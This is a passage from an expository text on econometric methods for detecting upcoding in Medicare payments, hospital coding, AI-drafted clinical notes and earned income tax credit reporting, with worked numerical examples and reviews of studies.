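The method fails if real illness changes along with enrollment. In the example, suppose the county's residents also became sicker while the private share grew, enough to add 0.01 to the average. The recorded average would rise by 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the estimated coding effect would be 0.15 instead of 0.10.

Geruso and Layton argue that illness would have to change implausibly fast to explain their result. They estimate that the average score would rise 6.4% in a county that went from no private enrollment to complete private enrollment, which is equivalent to 39% of the county's Medicare population becoming diabetic. For a 10-percentage-point rise in the private share, the equivalent is about 4%, which is still a lot for a year or two but less implausible.

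The one-year delay is useful evidence against a slow decline in health, which would have raised scores before private coding could affect them. It is weaker evidence against an increase in illness in the same year as enrollment, because new illnesses also take a year to reach the risk score. Better evidence against that possibility comes from data that insurers don't supply. Geruso and Layton found no clear relationship between private enrollment and either deaths among people over 65 or new cancers in the federal cancer registry, which covered about a quarter of the population.

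They also followed a small sample of people in Massachusetts who moved from an employer's or individual health plan at 64 to Medicare at 65. Risk scores stayed similar for those who chose traditional Medicare, but recorded diagnoses jumped in the year of the move for those who chose a private plan. Joining a private plan is unlikely to have made people sicker, so the jump probably reflects a change in how their diagnoses were recorded.

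None of these checks would reveal contamination, which makes a direct comparison understate the effect of the reward but can make the county method overstate it. Suppose that, as the private share goes from 20% to 40%, the 60 people still in traditional Medicare each gain 0.01 because their doctors copy private plans' coding. The county average then reaches 1.046, and the estimated effect is 0.13, even though the actual difference between the programs has shrunk to 0.09.

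The estimate also applies mainly to the people whose moves produced it. If private plans raise the scores of recent joiners more than those of longstanding members, the slope measures the effect on recent joiners. The county method still needs a weaker assumption than following individuals who switch plans, as Jacobs and Layton later did. Geruso and Layton's 2014 version of *Upcoding or Selection?* explains that a study of switchers must assume people change plans for reasons unrelated to their health. The county method works whatever their reasons, as long as the county's overall health doesn't change with enrollment.

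Geruso and Layton's estimate, like MedPAC's, measures excess payment and can't show whether the extra diagnoses are false, but it is much better protected against confounding.

### Ranking insurers whose true rates are unknown

County averages are of limited use to an auditor who has to choose which insurers to investigate. Chang and colleagues start from a model of how an insurer decides how much illness to report. It chooses a reported rate $d$ that maximizes

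$$R(d)-\lambda\,c(d-d^{*}).$$

Here $d^{*}$ is the true rate of the condition among the insurer's members, and $R$ is the payment. The cost of exaggerating, $c$, includes producing evidence and risking penalties, and it rises faster as the exaggeration grows. The gaming parameter $\lambda$ measures the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate, so a low $\lambda$ means the insurer games more readily.

For the two insurers described earlier, Chang and colleagues set $R(d)=d$ and $c(x)=x^2$. Each insurer exaggerates until a little more would cost as much as it earned. This happens at $1=2\lambda(d-d^{*})$, so the exaggeration is $1/(2\lambda)$. The first insurer, which has the healthier members, has $\lambda=10$ and exaggerates by 5 points, to 10%. The second has $\lambda=30$ and exaggerates by 1.7 points, to 13.7%.

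An auditor sees only the reported rates of 10% and 13.7%. If none of the first insurer's members has the condition, all 10 points are exaggeration and its $\lambda$ is 5. If 9.9% have it, the exaggeration is 0.1 points and $\lambda$ is 500. If the insurer is completely honest, $\lambda$ is infinite. The auditor can therefore conclude only that $\lambda$ is at least 5, which is why Chang and colleagues call the parameter partially identifiable. The same calculation gives a minimum of 3.66 for the second insurer. Ranking the insurers by these minimums would make the second look more prone to gaming, when it is actually three times as reluctant to game as the first.

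Now suppose both insurers had covered the first insurer's members, 5% of whom have the condition. The first reports 10%, and the second would have reported 6.7%. The true rate is the same for both, so the insurer that reports more must have the lower $\lambda$. The auditor can tell this without knowing the true rate.

How much each insurer exaggerates remains unknown, however. The difference between the two reports would also be 3.3 points if the second insurer were perfectly honest and the first had a $\lambda$ of 15. The comparison shows which insurer exaggerates more, but any exaggeration they share cancels out.

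Auditors can't reassign one insurer's members to another, so Chang and colleagues use the second insurer's coding of its own similar members to predict what it would have reported for the first insurer's members. In causal inference terms, the insurer is the treatment and the recorded diagnosis is the outcome. The prediction requires data on every relevant difference between members, and each insurer must have some members of every kind.

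The ranking also assumes that insurers face the same payment formula and the same basic costs of exaggerating, and differ only in their willingness to game. Any remaining difference between their reports counts as gaming, so an insurer whose doctors are unusually good at finding real diabetes would rank as one of the worst offenders. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in the quality of care.

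The method was tested on simulated data with 20 insurers, each with 500 members, where the true ranking was known. When members differed strongly between insurers, auditing the top seven insurers in the best causal ranking caught, on average, 86% of the five that gamed most, compared with 52% for a standard anomaly detector. Ranking by raw reported rates did worse than a random order when the differences were strongest, because the insurers that gamed most in the simulation had the healthiest members. When members didn't differ between insurers, the causal method had no advantage over the anomaly detector. These conditions favor the method because the simulation was built to satisfy all its assumptions.

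The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues lacked access to private insurers' claims, so they used a sample of 37,893 people to rank US states by how readily doctors in traditional Medicare recorded uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech pathology providers that are run for profit. It was the only one of the five strongest positive correlations that was significant at the 5% level, and one would expect about five significant results by chance among 104 comparisons. Four of the five involved for-profit providers, as one would expect if profit encourages upcoding, but those measures probably overlap a good deal.

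### Whether reported illnesses have real consequences

In a later paper with Zapzalka as first author, Chang's group set out to estimate how many diagnoses are false. They start from the fact that a real illness has effects that a false report of it doesn't. For example, metastatic cancer makes a person more likely to die within the year, but a false code for it doesn't.

Suppose a private insurer reports a serious condition in 1,000 members, of whom 800 have it and 200 do not. People with the condition have a 35% chance of dying within the year, and similar people without it have a 5% chance. In traditional Medicare, which serves as the reference population with accurate codes, people with the code have a risk 30 points higher. Among the private insurer's 1,000 members, the expected number of deaths is

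$$800\times 0.35+200\times 0.05=290.$$

That is 29%, only 24 points above the 5% among members without the code. The difference has fallen short by 6 points out of 30, so 20% of the codes are false. The general formula is

$$\text{misreporting rate}=\frac{\tau'-\tau}{\delta'}.$$

The apparent effect of the code on deaths among the private insurer's members is $\tau$, or 24 points in the example. The other two quantities come from the reference population, where researchers estimate how much the condition raises the risk of death for each kind of person. Averaging this over the kinds of people who have the code in the private plan gives $\tau'$, and averaging it over those who don't gives $\delta'$. Both are 30 points in the example because the condition is equally dangerous for everyone.

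A genuine response doesn't bias the estimate. If the insurer's preventive care reduced the real cases from 800 to 600, then 200 of the remaining 800 codes would be false, and the formula would correctly give 25%. In the simulated loan applications, where the consequence was defaulting on the loan, the estimates were right on average however many applicants had truly found work. They varied much more from run to run when employment had little effect on defaults, because the formula divides by that effect and dividing by a small number magnifies errors.

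For the real test, Zapzalka and colleagues used 166,539 people who had traditional Medicare throughout 2018 and were in a private plan for at least part of 2019. The reference population was 868,255 people who had not joined one. Each person's earlier illnesses came from traditional Medicare's records, so private insurers could not have altered them. The consequence they measured was death in 2019. They kept only conditions that raised the risk of death by more than 10 points and that at least 1% of the switchers had.

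| Condition | Estimated share of false codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **No effect on payment** | | |
| Delirium and encephalopathy | −1.1% | −10.1 to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | −1.8% | −7.4 to 1.2% |
| **Raises payment** | | |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukemia | 14.8% | 3.2 to 24.8% |
| Malnutrition | 16.5% | 5.4 to 24.1% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | 4.4% | 1.4 to 14.6% |
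| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | −1.7% | −10.9 to 16.9% |
| Sepsis and shock | 14.7% | −0.6 to 19.2% |
| Acute kidney failure | 2.7% | −3.1 to 13.3% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | 21.4% | 2.6 to 31.1% |
| Heart attack | 8.7% | −3.9 to 19.8% |

Insurers gain nothing by inventing the first two conditions, and the estimates for them are close to zero, as expected. Four of the eight conditions that raise payment have intervals entirely above zero. The malnutrition result agrees with other evidence, since private plans reported malnutrition far more often than traditional Medicare did, and CMS later stopped paying for it. But most of the intervals are wide, and the share of malnutrition codes that are false could be anywhere from about one in twenty to one in four. When Zapzalka and colleagues divided the private plans into the four largest insurers and all the others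 combined, only two of the five groups had a rate of false cancer codes clearly above zero.

### Mild cases can look false

The estimate requires a condition to be equally deadly in both populations, once people have the same recorded characteristics. This seems doubtful when private plans search for diagnoses and traditional Medicare's doctors omit some. Suppose all 1,000 of the private insurer's codes are true, but 300 are for mild cases with a 15% chance of death, of a sort that traditional Medicare rarely records. The expected number of deaths is

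$$700\times 0.35+300\times 0.15=290,$$

exactly as before. The formula would report that 20% of the codes are false when none are.

The two conditions that don't affect payment are only a partial safeguard. They are good evidence against a general difference, such as private plans keeping all seriously ill people alive longer. But insurers have no financial reason to search for mild cases of delirium or to invent cases, so the pattern in the table would appear whether they were searching for mild cases of the other conditions or inventing them.

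Sorting between plans could have a similar effect. The method can handle some sorting, such as sick people preferring one program to the other, but not the sickest cancer patients staying in traditional Medicare while those with a better outlook switch, because the switchers' cancer would then be less deadly. Geruso and Layton cite research suggesting that people want private plans less as their health gets worse. People with cancer often know about it when they choose a plan, whereas delirium tends to come on suddenly, so the comparison with delirium wouldn't reveal this kind of sorting.

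The estimate can also be too low, because the formula assumes the insurer gives false codes at random to people without the condition. More plausibly, an insurer would give false malnutrition codes to people who are already frail. If the 200 people with false codes had a 20% chance of dying instead of 5%, and the data didn't record their frailty, the insurer's 1,000 members would have 320 deaths. The estimated rate of false codes would then be 10%, half the true rate.

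### If insurers can manipulate the consequences too

Zapzalka and colleagues assume that insurers may change a person's health or misreport it, but do not otherwise tamper with the consequence. That is reasonable for deaths, which insurers can hardly fabricate. But of the 83 payment conditions in the data, only the eight in the table were deadly and common enough for deaths to be useful. Diabetes and obesity, for example, are not among them.

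Researchers would have to judge those conditions by something else, such as prescriptions or laboratory results. Economists similarly use a household's food spending as a trace of its true income. Suppose that 70% of people with some condition take a particular drug, compared with 10% of people without it, and that 200 of an insurer's 1,000 codes are again false. If the insurer doesn't influence prescribing, 58% of the 1,000 take the drug and the formula gives the correct 20%. If the insurer gets its doctors to prescribe the drug more freely, so that 40% of the people with false codes take it, the estimate falls to 10%. At 70% it falls to zero, and the false codes become undetectable. These patients may be worse off than if the insurer had only invented their diagnoses, because they are taking a drug they don't need.

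This kind of manipulation costs money, since a private plan usually has to pay for the drug, but that may not deter insurers much when the drug is cheap and the diagnosis pays well. Prescriptions were informative in the study by Meyers and colleagues partly because nobody was paying or auditing insurers based on them. If CMS began using prescriptions to detect false diagnoses, prescriptions would gradually become less reliable evidence.

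Estimates are most precise when they use the consequence that the condition affects most strongly. For many illnesses that will be treatment, but an insurer can influence treatment and mostly can't influence deaths. Where the data allow, it would make sense to estimate the share of false codes from both. If the estimate were zero from prescriptions and 20% from deaths, either the insurer would be treating people who aren't ill or its real patients would be dying less often than expected from the reference population. Laboratory results from before treatment began could help distinguish these explanations.

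## Hospitals and clinics: what happens when the reward or the tool changes

Private plans and traditional Medicare have different members, so much of the work of comparing them is adjusting for those differences. It can be easier to compare providers of the same kind when there is a change in the payment for a code, the rules for reporting it, or the software that writes the medical notes. Medicare created a good opportunity for this in 1988, when it changed hospital payments more for some diagnoses than for others.

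### A price change of many sizes

Since 1984, Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed price per admission that depends on the patient's diagnosis group, not on what the hospital spends. In 1987 there were 473 groups, and 190 of them formed pairs that shared a diagnosis, such as an irregular heartbeat. In each pair, the better-paid top code was for patients who had complications or were over 69, and the bottom code was for younger patients without complications.

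Officials then found that age alone made little difference to costs (Dafny and Dranove, 2006, *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*). From 1988, patients of any age needed a complication to qualify for the top code. When Medicare recalculated prices for the new groups, prices for top codes rose by 11.3% on average and prices for bottom codes fell by 6.2%. At a typical base price of $3,165, recording a complication became worth about $550 more per admission than before.

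The reform changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions, and Dafny (2005) found in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. According to NBER's summary of the study, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the recoding earned hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year, and hospitals recoded more in pairs of codes where the price gap had widened more.

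That last finding is the most persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three pairs changed as follows.

| Pair | Increase in the price gap | Increase in the share of patients with a top code |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 4 points |
| B | $500 | 7 points |
| C | $800 | 10 points |

The average increase is 7 points, and on its own it would prove little. Patients might have become sicker in 1988, or hospitals might have bought better coding software. But those changes would probably have affected all three pairs, and here each extra $100 goes with 1 more point. The relationship is

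$$\Delta s_p=a+b\,\Delta g_p+e_p,$$

where $\Delta g_p$ is the change in the price gap for pair $p$ and $\Delta s_p$ is the change in the share of its patients with the top code. The slope $b$ is 1 point per $100. The constant $a$, 2 points in this example, is the increase one would expect in a pair whose price gap hadn't changed, and $e_p$ covers whatever is peculiar to one pair.

A confounder could produce the slope without any response to price only if its effect were small in pair A, larger in pair B and largest in pair C. The same argument applies to the ski resorts' weekend snowfall, but it rules out fewer rival explanations there because the reward has only two sizes.

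If complications were increasing fastest in the diagnoses where they cost most to treat, the pairs with the biggest price changes might still have had the biggest real increases in illness. Dafny therefore looked at treatment as well as coding. In the diagnoses whose prices had risen, she found little evidence of longer stays, more surgery, more days in intensive care or higher total costs, except in elective diagnoses. Hospitals also did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses. A real increase in serious complications should have led to more treatment, so the patients had probably not become much sicker.

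The extra complications may still have been real. Before 1988, a patient over 69 qualified for the top code with or without complications, so hospitals had no financial reason to record them. After that they had a reason, and it was strongest where the price gap was widest. A hospital that had always treated these complications and only now began to record them would show the same slope. Dafny and Dranove therefore use "upcoding" for everything from careful record-keeping to outright manipulation.

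The slope also leaves out any response that was the same in every pair. If the reform led hospitals to hire coding consultants who raised codes equally in every pair, that effect would be part of the constant, along with the effects of sicker patients and new software. Geruso and Layton note more generally that studies of this kind show that coding follows payment but can't measure the total effect across all diagnoses.

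Dafny and Dranove calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", roughly the percentage by which its Medicare revenue would grow if it moved every bottom-code patient to the top code. The median jumped from 1.3 in 1987 to 6.3 in 1988, then began to fall as hospitals upcoded. Between 1989 and 1992, independent hospitals with more room left were more likely to hand over their management to for-profit chains. Those that did then upcoded more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. There was no such link between room to upcode and changes in management before 1988, or after 1992, when the government was cracking down on health care fraud. In a comparison of light and heavy coders, the light coders would therefore have been a poor reference population after a few years, since some of them had become heavy coders under for-profit management.

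### Infections that patients already had

In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals to treat certain infections that patients catch during their stay. It still pays if the hospital reports that the infection was present on admission, which usually means staff found it within 48 hours. A hospital can therefore avoid the loss by preventing infections or by reporting that patients arrived with them.

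Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, looked for the second response in two common types of infection, bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from catheters. They compared states rather than tracking hospitals over time, because earlier claims didn't show where patients had caught their infections. By January 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report harmful events, but the rules varied widely. Bastani and colleagues counted a state as strict if it required at least two of three things: the patient's record number, a detailed description of the event, and the cause of the event. Eight states qualified, including New York and Florida. Hospitals in those states faced the same Medicare payment rule as other hospitals but were more likely to be caught if they misreported.

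In a sample of Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010, after adjusting for patients' medical histories, hospitals in strict states reported about 12 fewer infections on admission and about 5 more hospital-acquired infections per 10,000 stays. Most differences between hospitals would not produce this combination. The following numbers, again invented, compare a strict state with a lax one under four explanations.

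| Explanation for 10,000 stays in each state | Reported as present on admission | Reported as acquired in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Strict state | 100 | 40 |
| Lax state, if its patients are more prone to infection | 110 | 44 |
| Lax state, if its hospitals prevent more infections | 100 | 30 |
| Lax state, if its hospitals relabel 10 infections | 110 | 30 |
| Lax state, if its hospitals test earlier | 110 | 30 |

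Patients who are more prone to infection raise the counts of both present-on-admission and hospital-acquired infections, while better prevention lowers only the hospital-acquired count. Relabeling moves cases from the hospital-acquired count to the present-on-admission count, as in the real data. But earlier testing does the same if hospitals in strict states test too late to show that 10 infections were present on admission and have to report them as hospital-acquired.

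The result therefore depends on the assumption that hospitals in lax states are no better than the others at finding infections in time. Bastani and colleagues couldn't observe this directly, but indirect evidence supports it. Hospitals in strict states did better at most tasks with a deadline and at removing urinary catheters promptly. Their heart attack patients also died less often (15.75% against 16.27%). Three-quarters of strict states had rules on nurse staffing, compared with 8% of the others, and nurses do most of the work of catching infections early.

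Another complication is that states might have passed strict laws because their hospitals had many infections. For hospital-acquired infections, Bastani and colleagues therefore used only the part of the difference in regulation that they could predict from a state's public spending, taxes and labor rules, and the result held.

They then estimated that hospitals in lax states had relabeled 2.26 bloodstream infections and 13.4 urinary infections per 10,000 stays. Over 6.9 million stays a year, that comes to 1,561 and 9,256 cases, together 18.5% of the infections these hospitals reported as present on admission. The estimate assumes that the adjustment for patients' health is complete. It also treats hospitals in strict states as perfectly honest, which makes it conservative.

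The cost to Medicare, about $200 million a year, is much less certain than the number of cases. Bloodstream infections account for $173 million of it because each costs over $100,000 to treat, but the 95% range for the number of these infections is 99 to 3,023, and the range for their total cost is about $2 million to $989 million.

Bastani and colleagues also varied the definition of a strict state. Their results suggest a gradient similar to the one in Dafny's study, but with the risk of being caught rather than the price. Having a reporting system was associated with about 5 fewer infections reported on admission per 10,000 stays, a difference that could be due to chance. Demanding rules on the patient, the event and the cause together were associated with about 14 fewer. The increase in hospital-acquired infections was less regular, ranging from 2 to 9 per 10,000 across definitions.

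Two audits of patients' charts had disagreed. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found that both kinds of misreporting were common, while a federal review of a few hundred records nationwide found very little. Small audits are unreliable when the infections are this rare.

### AI software that drafts the notes

A newer dispute concerns the adoption of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. Some also suggest billing codes. US doctors bill office visits at levels that reflect the complexity of the decisions or the time taken, and levels 4 and 5 pay most. If notes become longer, more visits may appear to qualify for those levels.

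The best evidence comes from a study at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, using data from 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars. For each adopter, they compared the change in billing after adoption with the change among other doctors over the same weeks. This removes the effects of lasting differences between doctors and of any drift that affects everybody.

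Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% range 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. In percentage terms, UCSF puts the weekly increases at 5.8% for units and 2.8% for visits, so the increase in billing per visit was roughly

$$\frac{1.058}{1.028}-1\approx 2.9\%.$$

About half of the extra revenue therefore came from seeing more patients, which is not upcoding. The rest came from billing more for each visit.

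The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison, but doctors chose whether and when to start. A doctor who had just decided to pay more attention to billing might have adopted a scribe for that reason. The adjustment for patients' health could also hide part of the effect. It uses illnesses recorded over the previous year, and once a doctor has used a scribe for some months, the scribe may have increased the number recorded.

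A multi-site study in the medical journal JAMA, which Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, linked scribes to 1.7% more visits a week and $167 more revenue a month per clinician. The figures are useful evidence of how many patients doctors see, but not of whether they bill more for each one.

Other figures are larger and harder to interpret. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects several from health systems and software vendors. Riverside Health in Virginia reported an 11% rise in doctors' billing units and 14% more of the diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments. At Texas Oncology, diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Vendors have a reason to publicize their best results, and comparing a clinic with its own past also captures the effects of anything else that changed there.

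Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* follows six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. In one system, 80% of new patients' visits reached those levels. The rise is hard to attribute to the scribes because there was no comparison group of non-users, most of the adoption came late in the period, and new national rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose a level, giving less weight to the patient's history and physical examination.

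Trilliant Health's earlier work gives some idea of the baseline drift. In doctors' offices generally, the share of visits with the level 4 code for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise, from one code alone, is close to the low end of the range for the six systems. Hospital coding was also rising before AI scribes existed. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, found that discharges at the highest intensity grew by 41% between 2011 and 2019 in five states. Changes in patients and hospitals would have produced growth of only 13%.

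Scribes probably raise billing per visit, by about 3% in the one study with a good comparison group. The increases of 10 points or more mostly lack a baseline, so they shouldn't be credited to the software.

### Inflated bills or fuller records

Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said that investors, insurers and providers all acknowledged in private that billing has gone up (Advisory Board, 2026). They disagree about the reason.

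Insurers suspect inflated bills. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated about $2.3 billion of extra spending. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* connects that spending to more aggressive coding with AI, but Blue Health Intelligence's analysis doesn't itself claim that AI was the cause, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. Some insurers have already acted, including Cigna, which in October 2025 began cutting many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one.

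Providers reply that the notes now record work doctors had always done. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims "unsubstantiated" and points to an aging population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Aging may explain part of the national trend, but it can't easily explain why billing rose more among adopters than among their colleagues in the same weeks. Underbilling is a better explanation. Dai and colleagues note that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions and understate how difficult a decision was.

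Trilliant Health also favors this explanation, and argues that fraud would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors in unrelated health systems. That may be true of fraud, but all six systems could shift toward higher codes without a conspiracy if one vendor tuned its product to raise revenue and sold it to all of them. One vendor's 2025 funding announcement advertised that its software "drives revenue-cycle performance".

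Insurers' decisions are also weak evidence of whether the notes overstated the visits, because insurers judge a claim largely by its notes. Holmgren and colleagues found no change in the share of claims that insurers denied, which UCSF takes as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. But denials wouldn't rise either if a scribe made the notes more persuasive than the visit justified.

Electronic medical records caused a similar argument some years ago, which Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin tested in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (2019). After Medicare began to require more specific evidence of complications in 2007, hospitals that already had electronic records reported 1.64 percentage points more top codes, relative to hospitals without them. This could have been inflation or simply easier record-keeping. So they also checked the hospital-acquired infections and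 other complications that Medicare had started to penalize in 2008. Hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of these too, although doing so lowered their revenue. A hospital using its software only to inflate bills would have had no reason to report them.

Top codes also increased only among medical patients, by 2.21 points, and fell by 2.03 points among surgical patients. Surgeons use electronic records less, so this again suggests that the software mattered because it made recording easier. This evidence is much better than a comparison of revenue alone, but it isn't conclusive, because a hospital might be scrupulous in coding infections that could lead to lawsuits and code generously elsewhere.

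### Evidence that could settle the dispute

AI scribes allow a more direct test because they start from a recording. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed notes. To estimate the software's effect, researchers would also need recordings of visits with clinicians who don't use it. Independent coders could listen to both sets, without seeing the notes or knowing who used a scribe, and decide which visits deserved a high billing level. If users billed 55% of their visits at a high level and non-users billed 48%, for example, researchers could check whether the coders found a similar gap.

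| | High-level visits according to the recordings, both groups | Non-users bill | Users bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller records | 55% | 48% | 55% |
| Inflated bills | 48% | 48% | 55% |

The bills are identical in the two rows, so no amount of billing data could distinguish them. The recordings could, but imperfectly, because a physical examination is mostly silent and doctors who use a scribe may learn to say more aloud so that the scribe captures it.

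Researchers could also use the test of unprofitable codes. A scribe that merely records more should add diagnoses that pay nothing and sometimes show that a visit deserved a lower level than the doctor would have billed. If nearly all the changes raise payment, inflated billing is more likely.

Dafny's comparison across prices might be even more informative for documentation software than it was for hospitals. In 1988, even an honest hospital had a reason to record more complications where the price gap was wider, because finding and documenting them took staff time. Software takes about the same effort to record a well-paid diagnosis as an unpaid one. If codes rise most where they pay most, honest documentation is a less plausible explanation, although doctors still have to approve the notes and may check the valuable parts more carefully. A health system could run this test on a single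 product by comparing patients whose insurers pay by the visit with patients for whom it receives a fixed sum.

Holmgren and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns doctors to use scribes, which would remove the doubt that arises when doctors choose for themselves. The trial would estimate more reliably how much scribes raise billing, but the recordings would still be needed to find out how much of the increase is deserved. It will become harder to run as scribes spread. GAO, the congressional watchdog, cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, so there are still plenty of doctors to assign to either group.

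## Tax credits: reported incomes that cluster at the best-paid point

Dafny could compare hospital codes whose prices had changed by different amounts. Economists who study a national tax can rarely make a similar comparison, because everyone faces the same schedule. But most schedules have kinks, incomes at which the tax on the next dollar suddenly changes. If unusually many people report the income at a kink, they are probably responding to the schedule. Economists can estimate how many would have reported that income anyway from the number of people with incomes a little above and below it.

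The US earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low-income workers, mainly those with children, has a much-studied kink. In 2009 the credit paid $57.7 billion to about 26 million tax filers. In 2010 dollars, a single parent of one child gets 34 cents for each dollar earned until the credit reaches its maximum of $3,050, at earnings of about $8,970. The credit stays at $3,050 until earnings reach about $16,450, then shrinks by 16 cents for each additional dollar earned and runs out at $35,535.

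A self-employed parent who earned $5,000 would get a credit of $1,700. Reporting $8,970 instead would raise the credit by $1,350, so some people have a reason to report income they never had. Reporting more than $8,970 adds payroll tax but no further credit, which makes the first kink the best-paid point.

*Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2013) found that, in 2008 tax records, the reported incomes of parents with one child cluster at this point. The incomes of parents with two or more children cluster at about $12,590, where their more generous credit stops growing. A popular salary might explain one of these clusters, but it doesn't explain both well.

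Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, had already found that only the self-employed cluster at the first kink, and that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the clustering. Employees can rarely choose their exact earnings, and their employers report their wages to the tax authority separately.

### From a spike to an elasticity

To measure a cluster, economists sort incomes into narrow bins and count the people in each. They leave out a window around the kink, fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts, and use the curve to estimate how many people would have been in the window without the kink. They subtract this estimate from the actual number to get the excess, then divide the excess by the expected number per bin. The result, called the excess mass, can be compared between large and small populations.

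Suppose the window consists of three $500 bins around a kink at $10,000. The curve predicts 1,000 people per bin, or 3,000 in all, but 3,900 people report incomes in the window. The excess mass is

$$\frac{3{,}900-3{,}000}{1{,}000}=0.9 \text{ of a bin}.$$

Each bin is $500 wide, so 0.9 of a bin is $450, and the 900 extra people are as many as one would normally find between $10,000 and $10,450. The standard interpretation is that they would have reported incomes in that range without the kink, but reported $10,000 instead to avoid the higher rate.

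How strong a response is that? Economists express it as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which income changes when the share of the next dollar that people keep changes by 1%. If the marginal rate rises from 0 to 10% at the kink, people keep 90 cents of the next dollar instead of the whole dollar. The elasticity is then

$$e\approx\frac{450/10{,}000}{\ln(1.00/0.90)}=\frac{0.045}{0.105}\approx 0.43.$$

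If the fitted curve is exactly right, random variation in the count gives a 95% range of about 0.37 to 0.49. As with the insurance clerks, nobody can say which 900 of the 3,900 people responded. The result is also the same whether they worked less or hid some of their income.

The reference here is the same population at other incomes, and the incentive affects part of it too. Everyone above $10,000 faces the 10% rate, so with an elasticity of 0.43, a person who would have earned $12,000 earns about $11,470 instead. Lu, Wang and Xie (2026) point out in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* that the only unaffected range is therefore below the kink. A curve fitted to both sides uses some incomes that the incentive has already changed.

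### Places where few people know the schedule

The method also needs a visible spike. Employees may respond to the EITC by taking an extra shift or a second job, but they usually can't stop at exactly $8,970. Their responses spread over a wide range of incomes, so the overall distribution looks smooth.

Chetty and colleagues therefore looked for people who behave as though the credit did not depend on their earnings. Knowledge of the federal credit varies by area, though the credit itself is the same everywhere. They cite interviews with 42 families, in which 90% had heard of the credit but only two families knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it. People who don't know how the credit varies with earnings have no reason to adjust their earnings to it, so areas where most people don't know this can serve as the reference population.

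Chetty and colleagues used the self-employed spike as a sign of how well people in an area knew the schedule, because nobody had surveyed that knowledge in every area. They divided the country into 899 areas by the first three digits of the ZIP code. For each area, they took the families with children that claimed the credit and calculated the share that had some self-employment income and reported total earnings within $500 of the first kink. In 2008 the share was 6.5% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. The tax records covered 1996 to 2009 and included about 78 million people who had probably qualified for the credit at some point.

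A low share might reflect honesty rather than ignorance. To distinguish the two, Chetty and colleagues followed 21.9 million people who moved between areas. People who moved from areas with average bunching to the tenth of areas with the most bunching became 1.9 percentage points more likely to report earnings at the kink. Within a year, they had closed about half the gap with existing residents. Their credits also rose by about $150 relative to those of people who moved between average areas.

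Moving to an area with 1 percentage point more bunching raised people's credits by about $60, but moving to one with 1 point less changed them by only $6, which could easily be chance. Knowledge would explain this asymmetry, since people can learn the credit schedule from new neighbors but don't forget it when they leave. If people instead adopted the local standard of honesty, their credits should have fallen when they moved to a more honest area. Comparing areas also suggests that knowledge matters, because the density of families claiming the credit explained 60% of the variation in bunching, while the rate of misreporting by other taxpayers in each state explained less than 1%.

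The comparison works only if people in low-bunching areas are unaware of the whole credit schedule, not only the kink. Chetty and colleagues checked this with self-employed people whose first child had just qualified them for a much larger credit. In the tenth of areas with the least bunching, the distribution of their reported incomes barely changed after the birth.

### What happens to wages when a first child is born

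Chetty and colleagues compared changes in wages around the birth of a first child, rather than comparing wages directly between Chicago and Rapid City, because the two cities have different industries and jobs. The birth raised the maximum credit a worker could get from $457 to $3,050. Having a child also affects work in other ways, but if those effects are similar everywhere, they cancel out when one compares areas where people know the credit schedule with areas where they don't.

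The outcome was employer-reported wages. These help determine the credit, so they aren't a held-out measure, but they are much harder to falsify than self-employment income because an employee would need the employer's help to change them. The effect was smaller but persisted among people who worked only for firms with at least 100 employees, where such collusion is less likely.

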